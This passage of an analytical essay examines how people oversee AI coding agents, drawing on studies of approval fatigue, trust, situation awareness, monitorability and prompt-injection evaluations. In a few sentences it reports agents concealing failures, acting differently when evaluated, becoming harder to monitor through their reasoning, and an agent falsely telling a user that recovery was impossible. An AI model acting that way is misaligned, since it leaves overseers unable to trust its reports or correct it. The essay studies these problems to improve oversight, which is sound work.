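The correlation in this table is 0.25. If the company gave everyone in the lower half a second reviewer, it would cover 15 of the 20 misses, which could well be worth the cost. But most of the developers in the lower half caught the mistake, so a low score would be poor evidence that a particular developer would miss it, and worse evidence that he was negligent. If the correlation were −0.15, which is also within the range, the higher half would account for 13 of the 20 misses, and the company would have assigned its extra reviewers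 to the wrong people.

These averages cover task performance in general, but a supervisor also needs to take over quickly when automation fails. Sethumadhavan (2009) and Clark and colleagues (2017) both found a significant correlation between awareness and takeover time after an automation problem. Their findings are more relevant to oversight, but significance does not show how many seconds a better awareness score saves, which a designer would want to know.

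Endsley also examined whether the tests detect differences in awareness that researchers expect, such as those between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies and SPAM in 64 percent. This is evidence against the claim that awareness is only a label applied after an accident, because the scores change with conditions that an experimenter sets. But Bakdash and colleagues note that in this part of the review, too, Endsley counted a study as a success if it had at least one significant result. She also counted it against the test when a study did not find the expected difference, although the theory that predicted the difference could have been wrong.

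### How well trust predicts reliance

Explanations based on trust can be circular too. "He let the command run because he trusted the agent" explains nothing if the only sign of trust is that he let it run. A questionnaire provides separate evidence of trust, so researchers can test how well people's answers predict what they do.

In the results reported so far, questionnaires have predicted behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so it accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation. A question about trust would probably do worse, because trust is one step further from behaviour. The result for the complacency questionnaire was even in the opposite direction from the one expected.

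Lee and See expect circumstances to affect whether trust leads to reliance, so a weak correlation between the two doesn't refute their theory. But if researchers can blame any mismatch on circumstances, no result would refute it. They could avoid this by naming the circumstances in advance. For example, they could predict that trust will affect reliance more when checking an answer takes ten minutes than when it takes ten seconds, and then vary the checking time.

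The timing of the questionnaire also matters, because someone who answers after a session has already seen whether the AI did well. Their trust score may therefore partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to predict.

Failure depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how much the user relies on it, so even a perfect forecast of reliance would not be enough to predict failure. Suppose one user accepts 95 percent of an agent's wrong outputs, but the agent is wrong only once in 100 tasks. That user accepts an error in about 1 percent of tasks. A warier user accepts only 60 percent of an agent's wrong outputs, but that agent is wrong once in ten tasks, so the user accepts an error in 6 percent of them. Ranking the two users by trust would wrongly identify the first as the one at greater risk.

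Chiou sees the same vagueness in research on trust as in research on automation failure. Most people would agree that automation has failed when a system does not meet a widely accepted expectation, but they may disagree about whether the system includes the people and the company around the machine, and about who decides what to expect of it. According to Chiou, Lee and See defined trust soundly, but researchers have measured it in dozens of different ways.

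One of her examples is the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, which rates the trustworthiness of an AI system. Its nine criteria come from standards for judging the work of human intelligence analysts, and include "customer relevance" and "visualization". Chiou and colleagues found that its ratings correlate surprisingly well with established trust questionnaires. The scorecard may measure trust, or both instruments may reflect a generally good impression of the system. The correlation doesn't show which is true, or that either instrument predicts reliance.

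Chiou accepts several meanings for such concepts, as long as researchers are open about how they use them. That works for discussion between disciplines, but to forecast failures, researchers need to choose one measurement before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever of the dozens of measurements happens to fit.

### Measurements taken before the failure

A measurement taken beforehand counts as a predictor only if it improves on forecasts made from information already available, such as task difficulty and the person's experience. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set a similar standard when they asked for theories to specify when they account for more or less of the variation in performance.

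An experiment with coding agents could apply this standard to awareness and trust together. Before starting work, each developer would fill in a trust questionnaire and take cognitive tests. The tests are needed because people with high cognitive ability may do well both at answering questions about a situation and at supervising an agent. *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (2006) made this kind of comparison between situation awareness and cognitive tests for a simulated air traffic control task.

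While the developers worked, the software would log how often they opened a command before approving it and how many small, harmless planted errors they caught. Dekker and Hollnagel prefer performance characteristics like these to states of mind. At random moments, the researchers would pause the agent and ask the developers what it had changed, what its plan was and what the next command would do. Much later, the agent would make one serious mistake.

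The researchers could then see which measurements helped to forecast who missed it. If the answers about the agent improved a forecast that already used the logs and the cognitive tests, awareness would add predictive information that those measures lack. If the answers added nothing, a company could rely on the logs, and Dekker and Hollnagel's advice would be right in practice. A review of physiological measures by Zhang and colleagues (2023) offers a hint in their favour. In some experiments, eye movements did not correlate with awareness scores but were more closely associated with performance than those scores were. The researchers could test trust in the same way. Even if a trust questionnaire added nothing to the forecast, it might help a company find out why people stop using a tool.

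The researchers should check each forecast on developers whose data they did not use to build it. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* used cognitive, physiological and behavioural measures from 31 people to predict their awareness scores during a complex task, and the errors were larger for people whose data the models had not been trained on. Differences between individuals accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation in scores, judging by the reported statistics. A company that bought such a model might therefore have to recalibrate it for each new employee. Even then, the model would predict an awareness score, which is only loosely connected to failure.

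Pausing the agent to question developers could also change the result. Kaber and Endsley kept their questions and their automation failures in separate trials, but this experiment needs both from the same developer to link the answers to the failure. None of the 11 studies in Endsley's review that looked for harm from SAGAT found any. The greater risk here is that the questions would help developers by reminding them to check what the agent is about to delete. To test for this, the researchers could pause the agent for everyone but question only a random half of the developers. If that half missed fewer serious mistakes, the questions would have improved the supervision they were supposed to measure, and a company might want to keep asking them.

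## How useful the schemes are for overseeing advanced AI

Asking developers what an agent has just changed may help them notice trouble. An overseer also has to judge whether an action is wrong, stop it before it does harm, and undo any harm already done. People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. Grigorev noticed the "terraform destroy" command but misjudged it. The alignment director at Meta noticed her agent's deletions and judged them correctly, but she could neither stop them in time nor undo them.

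Some definitions of oversight are broader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, also includes auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterwards. Noticing, judging, stopping and undoing mostly happen while people are using the system.

### One prediction from each scheme

Each scheme suggests which task an overseer will fail at, and when. The predictions below follow from the schemes' categories, but few of the researchers have made them about AI agents.

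| Scheme | Task at risk | An overseer will fail more often when | Result that would count against this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of automation | Stop | The agent acts first and reports afterwards | Overseers limit the damage equally well when the agent asks first |
| Trust and reliance | Judge | The agent has behaved well for a long time | Overseers catch as many harmful requests late in a session as early on |
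| Situation awareness | Notice | The danger depends on an earlier step the overseer did not see | Overseers who can't say what has changed catch as many errors as those who can |
| Failure mechanisms | Judge | Every component works, but they interact badly | Overseers diagnose bad interactions as well as broken parts |
| Conversation archetypes | Notice | The output is plausible but answers a slightly different request | Overseers object to such output as often as to obvious errors |
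| Agent failure modes | Stop, undo | No checkpoint comes before an irreversible step | Attentive overseers prevent as much harm without a checkpoint as with one |

The prediction from the agent failure modes is almost true by definition, since nobody can veto a step they never see. It is uncertain how much harm comes from missing checkpoints and how much comes from people approving steps without checking them properly at the checkpoints they have. Recent evidence is mainly about that question.

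### What people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of all requests. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. They may, but developers often send a plan back several times to refine it, so many of these rejections are probably ordinary editing.

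By June 2026, 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent).

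Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. They were therefore least effective on the commands auto mode allowed, where a second check was most needed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

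The experiment also supports the prediction from trust and reliance. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. But a long run of harmless requests makes people both more trusting and more tired, and the two need different remedies. An experimenter could separate them by giving half the testers a break before the dangerous command. If the break restored their performance, tiredness would be the more likely explanation. The early and late figures may also reflect different kinds of testers, since someone who approves everything quickly will reach 50 requests sooner.

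Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. More importantly, they lacked a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what they asked for. Anthropic found that when an earlier version of the classifier missed dangerous actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A tester in an invented project could not correct that mistake from memory, as a real user could.

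There is no figure for how often testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can tell whether they became worse at recognising danger during the session or only more reluctant to reject commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Levels of automation describe only how a person and a machine divide the work, so they leave out a second machine that checks the first. This omission could explain why the result seems to contradict their prediction, given that auto mode involves the person less. The comparison is also weak evidence about cause because users chose their own mode and unflagged sessions were left out.

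### How experienced developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All the developers used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The paper describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result.

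The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because they had split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. Some relied instead on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable. One developer found that giving an agent the right context did not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

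The developers also had trouble reviewing the agent's work. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something like a font size, because the agent had written the code. Each correction also meant another full review, in case the agent had changed something else. The developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Several also judged the result partly by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

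That assumption matters for the prediction from situation awareness. A developer who reads only the plan and the result has to guess what happened in between. Park and colleagues found the same lack of attention to agents' work in progress when they extended their study to 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. In the 30 threads they coded first, they marked 366 passages about reviewing and only 73 about monitoring, slightly fewer than the 74 about waiting. Some developers planned in such detail that they could leave agents running for days. Others had a second agent criticise the first one's plan until the two agreed.

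These counts show what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Park and colleagues also selected the threads with the most detail about supervision, which probably include few careless users. Neither study measured how many errors people missed.

Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Interruptions should have fallen if experience only made people complacent, so users may be moving from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is sensible if they look often enough, but the interviews suggest that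 many do not.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. An overseer needs attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and people get less practice in all of these when they use automation. Agents make the problem worse by producing more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can read.

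Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals such as whether users approve the result, which adds a feedback loop to Bainbridge's irony. When a tired user approves a fluent summary without checking it, the developer counts this as success, and the next version produces more summaries that are easy to approve, even if nobody intends it.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument covers both loss of attention and loss of professional skill. Attention can fade within an hour and recover after a rest, while skill fades over months or years and needs practice to restore. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits a loss of attention but doesn't show whether skill declined too. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other work, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody has yet shown that developers catch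 fewer of an agent's errors after a year of using agents than they did at the start.

They answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it does not show that adaptation will fail. Handing routine approvals to a classifier is itself an adaptation, and in Anthropic's experiment it worked much better than asking people to concentrate.

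Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but note that people seldom read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. A better display also can't fix a schedule that has one person approving requests all day. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want companies to rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people do some work without AI, and stop assigning the approval of output to people who benefit from approving it. These measures are their most useful proposal because they still work when the overseer stops paying attention.

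The third view is that well-aligned systems will not need human oversight. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while rules already require oversight. They add that training on human preferences cannot provide those advances if the preferences come from tired people, and that developers are moving toward feedback from AI anyway. That last point weakens their own argument about the feedback loop, because careless human approval can do less damage to a model that relies less on it.

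They propose testing the argument by having a company plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the overseer catches them. After a year, the company would learn whether overseers get worse at catching errors, and whether a break or retraining helps. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

### When failures are rare

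Planted errors would also make failures more common, which may be as important as measuring them. When harm is rare, most of an overseer's flags are wrong, for the same reason that most alarms for a rare hazard are false. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an overseer flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the overseer flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

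90 / (90 + 4,995) = 0.018

Fewer than 2 percent of this overseer's flags are correct, even though it is very good at the job. The table compares two other overseers. The first catches as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did and rejects 3 percent of harmless requests, about as often as real users reject requests of any kind. The second is the earlier version of Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

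| Overseer | Harmful actions flagged, out of 100 | Harmless actions flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good reviewer | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Reviewer like the testers | 14 | 2,997 | 0.5% |
| Classifier | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The classifier flags slightly fewer harmful actions than the very good reviewer, but its flags are about ten times as likely to be correct because it raises so few false alarms. The reviewer's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.09 percent for half of the reviewer's flags to be correct.

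Rarity affects attention in two ways. Like operators who learn to ignore false alarms, reviewers will reasonably learn to reject fewer actions. On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should reject an action only if the evidence for danger, measured as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed harm)

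where p is the share of actions that are harmful. If p is 0.001 and both mistakes cost the same, the evidence has to favour danger by 999 to 1. The bar falls as a missed harm becomes more costly, so the same person should be much stricter about deletions than about edits.

People also stop looking, so they may miss a rare event that they would have recognised easily if they had expected one. No weighing of trade-offs justifies missing it.

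The research on trust and reliance accounts for the first effect through response bias and for both effects through complacency. Situation awareness has a category for the second, "failure to monitor", but does not specify how rare an event must be before people stop monitoring. The other schemes do not account for frequency. "Approves without checking" is possible at level 5 whether one request in ten is harmful or one in a million, and a failure mechanism is classified the same way however often it occurs. The conversation archetypes and agent failure modes begin with a failure, so they leave out the long uneventful period before it. Among the agent schemes, Microsoft's "human-in-the-loop bypass" comes closest to covering these effects, but it requires an attacker, and ordinary work can also wear a user down.

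One practical response is to have a classifier screen the actions and send a person only those it flags. About one in six of the actions the person sees would then be harmful, instead of one in 1,000, which would give them good reason to stay alert. Auto mode asks a person to review actions only occasionally. After a block, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Either way, nobody reviews the harmful actions that the classifier allows. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

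### Systems that respond to supervision

The older schemes assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, as an autopilot does. A reliance experiment fixes which answers are wrong before the reviewer sees them, and a SAGAT test compares a person's answers with a true state that does not depend on who is asking. The assumption is a little odd in research on supervisory control, which took its name from an analogy with human staff, because staff may well work differently when their supervisor is watching.

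An AI agent's behavior may depend on how people oversee it. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about their feedback loop, an overseer's habits affect how the next version of the agent behaves. An agent may also respond to its overseer during a single task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite evidence that agents can behave differently in use than in evaluations, so an overseer who catches planted errors might still miss real ones. Designers can reduce the problem by limiting what an agent's account of its actions can influence. Anthropic's classifier, for example, receives the user's request and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's reasons for them.

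Researchers call a system monitorable to the extent that an overseer can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term in roughly this way and lists both mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things an overseer needs to detect. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use another AI model as the overseer, which reviews the system's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them.

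*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports the institute's results from testing frontier models before release. It found that many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It studied how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains, though both are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

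None of the schemes has a category for this trend, though several can describe its results. In the situation awareness scheme, a missing warning sign would be a level 1 error, because the information was absent or hard to detect. The joint activity researchers would say that the system had lost observability. The closest match is "limited visibility" in the agent taxonomy, but that category applies when users can't tell what an agent is doing. An overseer who reads an account that seems complete and convincing but leaves out what mattered would not report limited visibility.

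The finding also complicates the argument that the deployment configuration determines how agents fail. Suppose a company replaces a model with a successor that reveals less in its reasoning. The overseer then gets less information, even if every permission, checkpoint and log stays the same. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they say that what a person can see depends on the configuration and "not only" on the model, but their taxonomy records only the agent's autonomy, so it could not show the change.

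The loss would affect some overseers more than others. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did not read the reasoning anyway. Automated monitors and incident investigators depend on it much more, and neither appears as an overseer in the older schemes.

### Oversight in law and incident reports

The European Union has written one of the schemes into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, names automation bias and requires designs that allow overseers to remain aware of it. Mitchell and colleagues list other abilities the Act expects of overseers, which cover most of the tasks above: monitoring for anomalies (notice), interpreting outputs (judge), intervening (stop), and overriding or reversing outputs (undo). However, reversing an output is easier than reversing an action. A recruiter can set aside an AI's ranking of job applicants,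 but an overseer can't recover data an AI has deleted just by disregarding the deletion.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system is not high-risk just because it is an AI agent, so many coding agents will fall outside Article 14.

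Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since warnings can make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at every decision. A regulator could require evidence of this, such as the share of planted errors a company's reviewers catch after two hours of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is sound for reviewers who read each command, but in the company's own experiment, people rarely did.

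The schemes could also be useful for incident reports. Wang and colleagues could divide autonomy only into low and high because reports rarely include what needed approval, whether the agent was running in the background or what it was allowed to do. Other schemes require different facts. An investigator applying the research on reliance would need to know how many requests the person had approved that day and whether they had opened the last one. A record of what was on the screen would help in assessing situation awareness. For monitorability, it would help to know the model version and whether an automated monitor had reviewed the action.

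Software already logs most of this, so recording it would take little effort. A report should also include the source of each fact. Jason Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that recovery was impossible, and a form with one box for "recovery status" could have preserved that claim as a finding.

### Testing the schemes as forecasts

One evaluation has already tested the same model in different configurations. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access and no reviewer, and 5.83 percent of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic had an interest in how its rival's model performed, but both settings used the same model and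 the same attacks, so the difference is good evidence that configuration matters.

No user took part in the evaluation, so it does not show whether a person could have noticed, stopped or undone anything. A forecasting test of the schemes would have developers do their usual work with one model for several weeks, under randomly assigned configurations. Some would approve each command, some would approve a plan, and some would see only what a classifier had flagged. The software would occasionally present a planted error that looked dangerous but was harmless, such as an instruction to delete a disposable copy of a database.

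Before each planted error, a separate team for each scheme would forecast whether the developer would fail to notice, judge, stop or undo it. Each team would see only the facts its scheme uses, such as the permission settings for the levels team and the history of approvals for the reliance team. Every team's forecasts would be compared with a simple forecast based on how often people had failed in the past.

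The Brier score is a suitable way to compare them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so lower is better. Suppose half of the planted errors come early in a session and half come late, and developers miss 83 percent of the early ones and 95 percent of the late ones, as Anthropic's testers roughly did. Someone who always forecasts the average, 89 percent, would score

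0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098

Someone who knows when each error comes would score

½ (0.83 × 0.17) + ½ (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.094

That is an improvement of only about 4 percent, although developers catch more than three times as many errors early on. Nearly everyone misses the error, so there is little variation to predict. A scheme could therefore identify a real cause and still give forecasts barely better than the average.

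The researchers should also test whether each scheme leads to the right remedy. Each team would name one change in advance. The reliance team might choose a break every hour, the awareness team a summary of what has changed, and the agent team a confirmation step before any irreversible action. The researchers would assign these changes at random and compare how much simulated damage went uncaught. About 100 sessions per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 5 percent caught versus 17 percent.

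Finally, they would repeat the test with a newer model and the same configurations. If a scheme's forecasts got worse, the scheme probably relied on something about the old model that its categories do not record.
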